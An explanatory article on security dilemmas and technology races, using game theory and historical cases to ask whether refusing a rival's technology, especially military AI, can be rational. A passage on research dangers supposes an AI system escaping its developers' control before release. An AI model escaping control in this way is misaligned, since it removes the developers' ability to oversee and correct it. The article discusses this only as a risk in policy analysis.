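# Security dilemmas in technology competition: is it rational to refuse a rival's technology?

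## What is a security dilemma?

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so they respond and both sides may end up worse off. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how governments that want only to keep what they have can still arm against each other, and sometimes go to war. These steps are ordinary ones, and the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) gives the examples of building weapons, putting forces on alert and forming alliances. Developing a new technology can have the same effect, so the idea matters to any government considering a refusal, meaning a decision not to research, build, deploy or use a technology that a rival is free to pursue.

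The idea dates from the early Cold War. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), the historian Herbert Butterfield argued that while a great war lasts, each side sees only the other's sins. Long afterwards, he thought, historians often find that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. In his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their suspicion of one another, according to *‘To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place’* (2008), an article on the early theorists.

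John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of an authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them. Groups without such an authority must protect themselves, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Herz thought this vicious circle was as old as recorded history and also occurred among groups other than states.

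Most later writers start from Robert Jervis's definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security" also "decrease the security of others". Jervis also asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, and most of what follows builds on that question.

### How the dilemma works

No authority stands above governments to enforce the promises they make to each other. Each government must therefore consider what a rival could do as well as what it intends to do, and intentions are hard to read. Even a correct reading may not last, since leaders cannot bind their successors, who may want different things. So a cautious government takes some step to protect itself. Most steps that private individuals take to protect themselves, such as putting bars on a window, threaten no one else, but military steps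 usually alarm other governments, including those that had no plans to attack.

Jervis illustrates the point with Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a fleet that can do that can also raid a coast, stop another country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy held German trade and colonies hostage, whether they intended it or not.

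Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can describe such situations compactly. A payoff is how good or bad an outcome is for a player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best response to anything the other player might do. In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

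Officials reasoned this way well before they had the vocabulary for it. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build a line. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, but at great cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. Nicholson favoured building.

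If Russia built a railway, Britain's best response was to build one too. But Nicholson's memorandum listed only three of the four possible outcomes. It left out the one in which neither side builds, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Without that outcome, nobody can tell whether building was Britain's dominant strategy. If Britain preferred being the only builder to having no railways, building was dominant, and two sides with such preferences may be in a prisoner's dilemma. If Britain preferred having no railways, its best choice depended on what it expected Russia to do, as in a stag hunt.

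In Jervis's account, the payoff that most intensifies the dilemma is the loss a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single surprise could destroy has to act at the first ambiguous sign. The central disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was how large this loss would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

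*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Charles Glaser, 1997) identifies a gap in this explanation. A rival that feels less secure may be deterred, so it is unclear why its insecurity should be bad for the other state. Jervis's explanation was that the rival arms in response, reversing the first state's gain. That shows only that the first state ends up less safe than it was just after its own build-up, not that it is less safe than it was at the start. Unless the state ends up less safe than it started, the dilemma amounts to little more than wasted money.

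Glaser restated the dilemma by specifying how a state's build-up can make it less secure. The build-up and the rival's response may change the character of war, for example by leaving both sides with forces better suited to attack than to defence. A frightened rival may also decide it needs territory for its safety that it did not want before. And the build-up may change the rival's beliefs about what kind of state it faces. On this account, arming is sometimes right even when the rival will arm in reply, because the reply may reduce the state's security less than staying weak would.

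### Fear or ambition

Glaser calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. A security seeker wants only to be safe. Much of the argument over how to treat a rival is about which kind of state the rival is.

In Jervis's spiral model, fear drives the conflict. Each side arms because it is afraid and takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, so firmness makes things worse. In the deterrence model, ambition drives the conflict. A greedy rival takes restraint for weakness, so restraint invites attack and firmness keeps the peace. Because the two models recommend opposite policies, a government that misjudges its rival can be too firm or too restrained. Jervis thinks France may have fed a needless spiral in the 1920s by demanding so much security against Germany. In the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War,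 British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with what it had, but Hitler's Germany was not.

Frightened and greedy rivals both buy weapons, so the same behaviour fits both models. Governments that cannot tell the two apart tend to assume the rival is greedy, which Glaser argues is a mistake in logic. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is greedy, and the rival then arms. If a frightened rival would be just as likely to arm as a greedy one, arming is not evidence of greed, and the estimate should stay at 30%. Two rational sides will therefore spiral only if something else happens as well.

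Glaser, citing work by Andrew Kydd, identifies the additional factor as what each side thinks the other already knows. If the government believes its own peaceful aims are obvious, it will think that a rival seeking only security has little reason to arm. Suppose it judges such a rival half as likely to arm as a greedy state. If the rival arms, Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities, now raises the government's estimate that the rival is greedy from 30% to about 46%. The figures are invented to show the direction of the change. The rival, seeing the government's hostile reaction, can reason the same way about the government.

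In a 1949 Senate hearing, American Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the North Atlantic Treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression, even if the Soviets objected out of fear.

Not every rivalry is a misunderstanding. Randall Schweller, whom Glaser cites as a dissenter, argued that when a truly greedy state is present, other states face a threat rather than a security dilemma. Jervis himself used the label sparingly. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise that a later article by Jervis denied that the security dilemma had caused the Cold War, the rivalry people most often apply it to.

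### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

Anarchy is constant, yet states do not always arm against each other at full speed. Jervis explains the variation with two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology and geography. Oceans, mountains and fortifications favour the defender. The second is whether weapons and postures that protect a state look different from those that threaten its neighbours.

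The balance between attack and defence matters in two ways. The first is cost, or how much a state must spend to offset a dollar of the other side's attacking forces. Suppose, again only for illustration, that defence is cheap enough for each reply to be half the size of the step that provoked it. An initial build-up of 100 then leads to replies of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the two sides' total never passes 200. If each reply has to be larger than the step before it, the build-up has no end. The second is timing. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis becomes dangerous even between governments that both want peace, because each risks a serious disadvantage by waiting.

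The second variable, whether the means of defence can also be used for attack, is more fundamental. If a state can buy defences that are useless for attack, it can make itself safer without frightening others. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons.

Put together, the two variables give four possible worlds. Jervis has a nuclear example for each.

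| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Example: land-based missiles that each carry several separately aimed warheads | The dilemma operates, but both sides can be reasonably safe. Example: land-based missiles that are hard to destroy |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that an enemy can hunt down | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that an enemy cannot find |

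A hypothetical example shows why the number of warheads per missile matters in the top row. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in hardened silos, and destroying a silo with certainty takes two warheads. With six warheads on each missile, an attacker can destroy the whole enemy force with 34 missiles and keep 66 in reserve. Both sides know this, so both have reason to fire first. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would use up all 100 missiles to destroy 50, leaving the enemy with half its force, so waiting is safe. In both cases, the same missiles can be used to deter or to attack, so the other side can't tell which is intended from seeing them built.

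That link does not hold for submarines. A state attacks its rival's submarines mainly with anti-submarine weapons, which it buys separately from its own submarines' missiles. So in the bottom row, a state that wants only to deter can build missile submarines without buying anti-submarine weapons. Jervis proposes that such a state refuse to research or buy those weapons as a way to show peaceful intentions. But he also notes that a state that does no anti-submarine research cannot know how well its own submarines are hidden.

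Nuclear strategy reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When each side's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, a system that protects cities counts as offensive because its owner can attack without fearing retaliation.

The scheme's usefulness depends on whether anyone can measure the balance between offence and defence, and past judgments have often been wrong. Before 1914 Europe's leaders expected short, decisive offensives, as in Bismarck's wars, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France then expected the defence to dominate the next war too, but German armour overran France. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses held that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis took no side. He is also inconsistent about Europe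 before 1914. He places it close to the doubly dangerous world based on what leaders believed, but in the doubly stable one based on the technology they had. Yet elsewhere he says that for most of the decades before the war nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe. Glaser also cites James Fearon's argument that the frequency of war over long historical periods contradicts the theory's predictions.

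The other variable, whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, also has critics. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the wars, quipped that the answer depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. Examples support his view. Tanks led the German breakthrough in 1940, and tanks in a proper French reserve would have been the best means of stopping it. Egypt could not have attacked in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. A peaceful state may also want offensive arms, for instance to retake lost ground or to help an ally. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered critics of the distinction that some weapons clearly fall on one side or the other, even if no precise line can be drawn. Jervis agrees, and asks only whether a weapon is *more* useful in attack than in defence. This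 test works for forts and fixed guns, but much less well for a technology that armies, hospitals and banks all use.

### Arms races, technology races and copying

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side increases or improves its weapons in response to the other. A technology race is a competition to develop or adopt a new capability first, whether or not it is a weapon. The nineteenth-century spread of industry was closer to a technology race. Countries that industrialised early gained wealth, which then brought military power. A state goes further and copies its rival's methods when it also uses a capability the way the rival does, for example by leaving as much to machines or testing as little. A state can compete hard for a technology without using it as its rival does.

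In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that the phrase "AI arms race" did not fit because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. For the military part of the competition, he used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, caused by the pressure of the rivalry itself. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year in real terms, while growth in an arms race is above 10% and sometimes 20 to 25%. Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but their spending fell far short. Bloomberg Government estimated that American defence research and development on AI was $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion.

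The conclusion holds, at least for that year, even though 0.7% is a share and Wallace's test concerns growth. AI spending would have had to rise about fifteenfold in twelve months to push the whole budget up by 10% on its own. But the estimate is six years old, and a test based on defence budgets will miss a contest that private companies mostly pay for. Scharre noted that most AI investment was private and took this as a further reason not to speak of an *arms* race, though it is an equally good reason not to be reassured by the defence figures.

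He argued that military AI is a security dilemma even though it is not an arms race, and his main example is speed. Machines react faster than people, so if one side hands more decisions to machines, the other becomes less safe and may do the same just to keep up. Robert Work, then the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions on their own, "even if they're bad". Work was asking about copying a method that he thought might be worse. Each side could keep copying the other until wars moved too fast for anyone to control, and neither would have gained an advantage. High-speed automated trading has contributed to a smaller problem of this kind in stock markets, the sudden collapses known as flash crashes. Regulators there introduced automatic halts that bind every trader. Under anarchy, states have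 no regulator, so they would have to agree on the halts themselves.

Scharre thought the United States should keep competing rather than choose refusal, while testing its systems properly and urging others to do the same. He also advised governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race was under way, because the claim encourages other states to cut their own testing short.

American officials have since taken the opposite approach. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy to accelerate "America's military AI dominance". The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame criticises this course as costly and likely to raise the risk of later conflict. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment",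 meaning AI systems that do not fully share human aims. Vice President Vance has gone further, warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

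## What is the argument that a group must pursue a technology to survive?

Vance's warning is a short form of the race argument, the claim that a group must pursue a technology despite ethical objections, because rivals will pursue it and a group that abstains will not survive. People who use the argument seldom set it out in full. It has five premises:

1. The rival will pursue the technology whatever the group does.
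2. Whoever has the technology can defeat or dominate whoever lacks it.
3. Nothing except having the technology protects a group from a rival that has it.
4. Pursuing the technology is less dangerous than going without it.
5. Survival outranks the ethical objections.

If all five are true, the group must pursue the technology.

The first four premises are factual claims about what rivals will do, what the technology can do and how dangerous it is, so evidence can count for or against them. The fifth is moral, so evidence about rivals or weapons can't settle it. The fourth also requires some moral judgment, because comparing two dangers means deciding how bad each outcome would be. A person who thinks foreign rule is nearly as bad as extinction will accept a riskier technology than someone who thinks a conquered people can recover.

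Each factual premise rules out an alternative to racing. If the rival would hold back for as long as the group did, the group could try conditional refusal, refusing the technology only as long as the rival does. If the technology brings wealth or prestige but no power to dominate, a group without it is poorer but still free. If fortifications or allies would protect the group well enough, it can rely on those. If the technology is likely enough to destroy the people who build it, building it is a bad way to try to survive.

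The premises also all have to be true. Suppose a government gives each of the first three an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A 51% chance of ending up at a rival's mercy could still justify a large risk, but it is about half the danger the government would face if the premises were certain. The government should weigh this smaller danger against the risk of pursuing the technology.

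The argument also has a gap, because a rival that could dominate its neighbour might only want to be safe and never use its advantage. Supporters of the race argument can reply, as Jervis's cautious government would, that a rival's intentions are uncertain and may change. This is a good reason to worry about what the rival could do, but it does not justify treating defeat as certain, as supporters usually do.

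### How the argument developed

Andrew Bard Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), imagined a group of tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose it. But suppose one tribe wants to expand. It kills the people of a neighbouring tribe and takes their land. It defeats another tribe and makes the survivors serve it. A third flees to remote land that nobody wants, and the aggressor takes over its old home. The remaining tribes decide to fight, but to resist an enemy that is better armed or organised, they have to adopt similar methods. The four possible fates are therefore destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation, and all of them spread the aggressor's methods. Schmookler concluded that "no one is free to choose peace", while any one society can force the rest to seek power.

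Schmookler's main addition was the idea of selection. He compared societies to a British moth species that darkened over generations because predators could easily see the pale moths against coal dust. The moths did not aim to be dark, and societies can likewise become more powerful over the centuries even if most people in them care mainly about other things, because the weaker societies disappear. Schmookler stressed that this process is slow, and that a weak society can live beside a strong one for generations or even centuries.

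Schmookler wanted to explain why civilisation had so often developed in ways that people would not have chosen, not to recommend that anyone race. In his parable, even the tribes that defend themselves successfully lose something. This is a problem for anyone who puts survival first, since a tribe that becomes like its enemy may give up part of what it was fighting to keep. He acknowledged that although the major changes in human society have made societies better at competing, many of them also serve other purposes, so the trend alone does not prove that selection caused it.

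The parable also omits some of the tribes' options. They could form an alliance, or build walls, which would protect them without helping them conquer anyone. How well walls would work depends on the offence-defence balance. Where defence is easy, a threatened tribe can survive while copying very little.

Kenneth Waltz had already applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). When some states do relatively well, he argued, the others copy them or fall behind, so competitors come to resemble each other, especially in their weapons and military methods. His argument does not require governments to be rational, because those that choose badly suffer whether or not they understand why. John Mearsheimer argues in *Reckless States and Realism* that if states often behave recklessly, as Waltz assumed, the world is more competitive than Waltz described. If Mearsheimer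 is right, a group cannot count on its rival to hold back just because racing would be foolish. The pressure to copy has varied over time, however. *Technological Change and the International System*, which follows twenty technologies over about two centuries, shows countries adopting them in waves.

Schmookler's parable requires at least one aggressor, but the version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) does not. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected machines with greater than human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he thought governments could not prevent this even if all of them were terrified of it. He wrote that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a very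 strong form of the claim that the rival will go ahead regardless, because it covers every advance in automation and every possible rival. Vinge gave little evidence for it, and the only bans he mentioned in making the point were fictional.

Vinge reasoned in the same way about safety. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines. He believed that someone would build the technology and that it might cause human extinction, which is different from believing that a group must build it to survive. He hoped only that people could influence the conditions under which the machines arrived.

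The political scientist Allan Dafoe has given the selection argument a more careful form in his work on technological determinism, a family of views that emphasise how far technology follows its own course and shapes society. His explanation for this is "military–economic adaptationism", in which economic as well as military competition limits which technologies, and which ways of organising society around them, can last. Dafoe also thought that how much competition seems to matter depends on the scale at which one looks. Someone who studies one country over a few years will mostly see people arguing over a technology and shaping it to suit themselves, while someone who studies many societies over centuries will see more of the effect of competition. A government deciding about one technology this year is working at the smaller scale, where it has more room to choose.

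### Whether racing is rational and whether it is selected

The race argument often conflates two claims, either of which can be true when the other is false. The first is that racing is rational, meaning that each group best serves its own aims by racing. The second is that competition eliminates groups that do not race.

The railway to Seistan shows that racing can be rational when nobody's survival is at stake. Even if building the railway was Britain's dominant strategy, refusing would only have left it worse off on a distant frontier.

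For the opposite case, imagine 200 states and a technology that helps in war but is dangerous to adopt. In this example, with invented figures, half the states adopt the technology, and it immediately causes 10% of them to collapse. Each year after that, conquerors destroy 0.1% of the remaining adopters and 0.5% of the states that refused.

| | States that adopt the technology | States that refuse it |
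|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 100 | 100 |
| **After 20 years** | 88 | 90 |
| **After 300 years** | 67 | 22 |

Competition works against refusal here, since adopters outnumber refusers by three to one after three centuries. But a government that cares mainly about the next twenty years has a slightly better chance of surviving them if it refuses. Adopting is rational only for a government that looks much further ahead, and few governments plan for three hundred years.

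The fact that most surviving states have a certain technology does not show that each was wise to adopt it, because the states it ruined are missing from the count. Selection also requires many groups and a long time, so it is a poor guide to a contest in which two rivals develop a technology once and a single mistake might ruin both.

### The argument in the contest over AI

In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, took the remark as a sign of a growing belief in many countries that advances in AI would be critical to the future. Putin's claim is an extreme form of the premise about domination.

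American versions of the argument soon became more detailed. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison suggests that AGI would be a decisive weapon, which is one of the claims the race argument has to establish.

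Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he described AI as a decisive strategic technology, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead. He also argued that a lead makes the technology safer, because a country must be well ahead to slow down at the dangerous moments without being overtaken.

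His point about safety is a reply to the objection that AI is too dangerous to race for. But it works only if the lead is large and the leader is willing to give some of it up. A government that believes its survival depends on staying ahead will find that hard. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose such a race, and cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

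By September 2026 the argument had become a standard reply to calls for an AI slowdown, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, The Straits Times). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

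These statements differ in strength. Johnson spoke of losing an edge, and a country can lose its edge in a technology without losing its independence. It is unclear from Trump's slogan what the winner would gain. Bessent's ranking comes closest to a full premise for the argument, because if falling behind China is the biggest risk, every risk from the technology itself must be smaller. That is a factual claim about how dangerous AI is, so supporting it requires evidence about AI as well as China.

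Bessent also told a House committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. The general race argument applies equally well to any country, including China, but this claim depends on one side deserving to win, and officials in Beijing would presumably disagree about which side that is. Bessent does not rule out all cooperation, however. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early October he said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China.

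Some of the Chinese commentators Qi interviewed made the same prediction about Americans that Americans make about China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said no US company would really slow down and each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, objected that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. *Global Times* has an interest in presenting American caution as a trick, so its choice of experts proves little about Chinese policy. But if each side believes the other will race regardless, each has a reason to race, and racing confirms the other's belief. Whether China is racing to AGI is disputed.

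Many of the people who make the argument also profit from it. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes how technology companies have used the race with China to seek military contracts and lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after his essay appeared, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer accepts that some supporters of the argument have legitimate concerns. Their financial interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check its premises independently.

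### Research, building, deployment and use

Ethical objections rarely apply equally to everything a group might do with a technology. A state could refuse to research it, build it, put it into service or use it. The race argument implies that some of these refusals would harm the state much more than others.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state objects to weapons that choose their own targets, and that such weapons take five years to research, two years to build and six months to deploy. The state can change its mind at any time, but it then has to complete every step it skipped.

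| The state refuses to | What it already has | Time needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the weapon** | Weapons in service | None |
| **Deploy it** | Tested weapons in storage | 6 months |
| **Build it** | Designs and trained engineers | 2½ years |
| **Research it** | Nothing | 7½ years |

With two years' warning before a rival's weapons became a serious threat, the state could safely refuse to use or deploy its own. If it had refused to build them, it would be six months too late, and if it had refused to do the research, it would be five and a half years too late. With three years' warning, it could also safely refuse to build them. A group that is good at finding out what its rival is doing can therefore safely refuse more of these steps.

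There are two other reasons why the argument is strongest for research. Research is comparatively easy to hide, so a group can't easily tell whether its rival has stopped. Research is also how a group finds out whether the technology would be decisive and whether any defence exists, as in Jervis's example of anti-submarine research.

The survival argument is weakest as a case for using a technology. A group may be able to deter a rival with a weapon it never fires, so the need for protection can justify having the weapon without justifying its use. Use is also often visible, which makes it easier for a group to refuse on the condition that its rival does too. Many ethical objections are mainly about use, because that is when the weapon harms people.

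This ordering suits weapons better than technologies whose benefits come from everyday use. A country that designs excellent factory robots but keeps them in storage will still lose business to a country that uses them. Military AI may be similar. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that "most rapidly and effectively" integrates new technology into war-fighting wins. If Wang is right, countries face pressure to use the technology well, not just to have it. Using it well may mean using it less often or more slowly than a rival does.

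The ordering can also fail when research or building is itself dangerous. A laboratory can accidentally release a pathogen before anyone has decided to make a weapon, and an AI system could escape its developers' control before they release it to the public. In such cases, the stage at which a group has the most to fear from falling behind is also one at which going ahead may do irreversible harm. In the September debate, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei had already said, in the essay Sacks was responding to, that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

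## Is a technology race a prisoner's dilemma?

A company or country deciding whether it can safely slow down has to consider what it would gain by racing alone and what it would lose by holding back alone. Game theorists classify contests by how the players rank outcomes like these. People arguing about technology usually call a race a zero-sum game, which is nearly always wrong, or a prisoner's dilemma, which is sometimes right but depends on a preference they seldom state.

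In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one side gains the other loses. The players can never both prefer one outcome to another, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Most technology races are not zero-sum. Rival railways to Seistan, for instance, would have left both Britain and Russia poorer. When both sides can lose, their interests conflict only in part, and both would gain from avoiding the shared loss.

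Few governments care only about the size of their lead over a rival, since a government that did would be indifferent to an accident that harmed both countries equally. If both governments did care only about their lead, the race would be zero-sum. The lead would be zero whether both raced at the same speed or both refrained, so neither would gain from an agreement to refrain, even if it were perfectly enforced.

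### Four games

Suppose two similar rivals each choose whether to race or refrain (refuse to build the technology). Each side can rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table gives either side's payoffs under four of the possible rankings, which cover most of the argument.

| | Both refrain | This side races alone | Both race | This side refrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
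| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Deadlock** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy. It yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. A promise not to build is hard to believe because each side would do better by breaking it, whatever the other does. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same ranking to citizens who would each like the others to pay for national defence. The state solves that problem by taxing everyone, but under anarchy no authority can tax states.

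The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) retell in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone. In a race with this structure, each side likes mutual restraint best and would race only if it expected the other to. Conditional refusal therefore has no downside if the rival does refrain, but unilateral refusal can still end badly.

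In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If a technology race has this structure, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both sides, so the best response to a rival that is certain to race is to hold back. The race argument's first premise, "they will build it whatever we do", is then a reason to refrain rather than to race. Each side also has a reason to make its own programme look unstoppable, so that the other gives way.

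In deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Refusing to build gives up something the country wants, and even a treaty that worked perfectly would leave both sides worse off in their own view. Electricity was probably a case of deadlock. A government in deadlock may still say that its rival forces it to race, but it would want the technology even without a rival.

Two countries can end up in a race even if only one of them ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. That country will race, and if the other ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt, it will race too once it knows this.

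Whether a contest looks more like a stag hunt or like chicken depends partly on the technology. Using a simple bargaining game, Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other, as in a stag hunt, when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness on one side discourages it on the other, as in chicken.

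### How much trust restraint requires

Trust makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a side does better to refrain if it can trust its rival to refrain too. With the table's payoffs, if the rival refrains with probability p, refraining yields 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.5, so refraining has the higher average payoff when the rival is more than 50% likely to refrain.

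Suppose that refraining alone is catastrophic, with a payoff of −10 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92%. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each would refrain if it were sure the other would. But a government that is 90% sure its rival will refrain now races.

Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust between states on this kind of calculation. His states do not know whether a rival would return restraint or would race regardless. Acemoglu and Wolitzky restate his model on a scale where mutual restraint is worth 1 and a mutual race is worth 0. Let g be the payoff from racing alone and l the loss from refraining alone. A side can afford to refrain only if it puts the chance that its rival is a committed racer no higher than

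(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

On this scale, the stag hunt in the table has g = 0.5 and l = 0.5, so restraint is rational only if mistrust is at most 50%. In the catastrophic version, l is 6 and the limit falls to about 8%.

Both sides have to meet this condition. If everyone knows the first country would return restraint, but that country badly mistrusts the second, it will race out of fear. The second will expect this and race too, even if it would have been happy to refrain. Even trust on both sides doesn't guarantee restraint, because two countries that could safely refrain will still race if each expects the other to race.

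If one side moves first and the other can see what it did, the first mover needs less trust to show restraint, because its rival will respond to racing by racing. With the table's payoffs, it needs only a one-in-three chance that the rival will return its restraint. In the catastrophic version it needs about 86%, down from 92% when both move at once. These figures assume that the rival sees correctly. If there is a 10% chance that a well-meaning rival mistakes restraint for racing and races in response, the first mover in the catastrophic version must be about 95% sure that its rival means well, which is more than the 92% needed when both move at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that such mistakes are more likely where military activity is hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. Work in a closed laboratory is also hard to observe.

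In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly gestures, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of his model, strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted.

### How fear spreads

Peaceful states can end up in a race even when committed racers are rare and trust should therefore be easy. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which even a tiny chance of facing a committed racer makes a race certain. In their model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own financial, moral or political reasons not to build, but not the other's. A few types of government would build regardless of what the rival did, and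 all the others like mutual restraint best.

An example with invented figures shows how restraint breaks down. Suppose a government loses 10 by falling behind and gains 0.4 by getting ahead, and the possible costs of building are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A government with a cost below 0.4 builds whatever its rival does, and 5% of governments have a cost that low. A 5% chance that the rival builds makes building worthwhile at any cost up to 0.88, which covers 11% of governments. If 11% will build, building becomes worthwhile for 18%. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Each government can work through these steps on its own and decide to build without seeing any other government do so.

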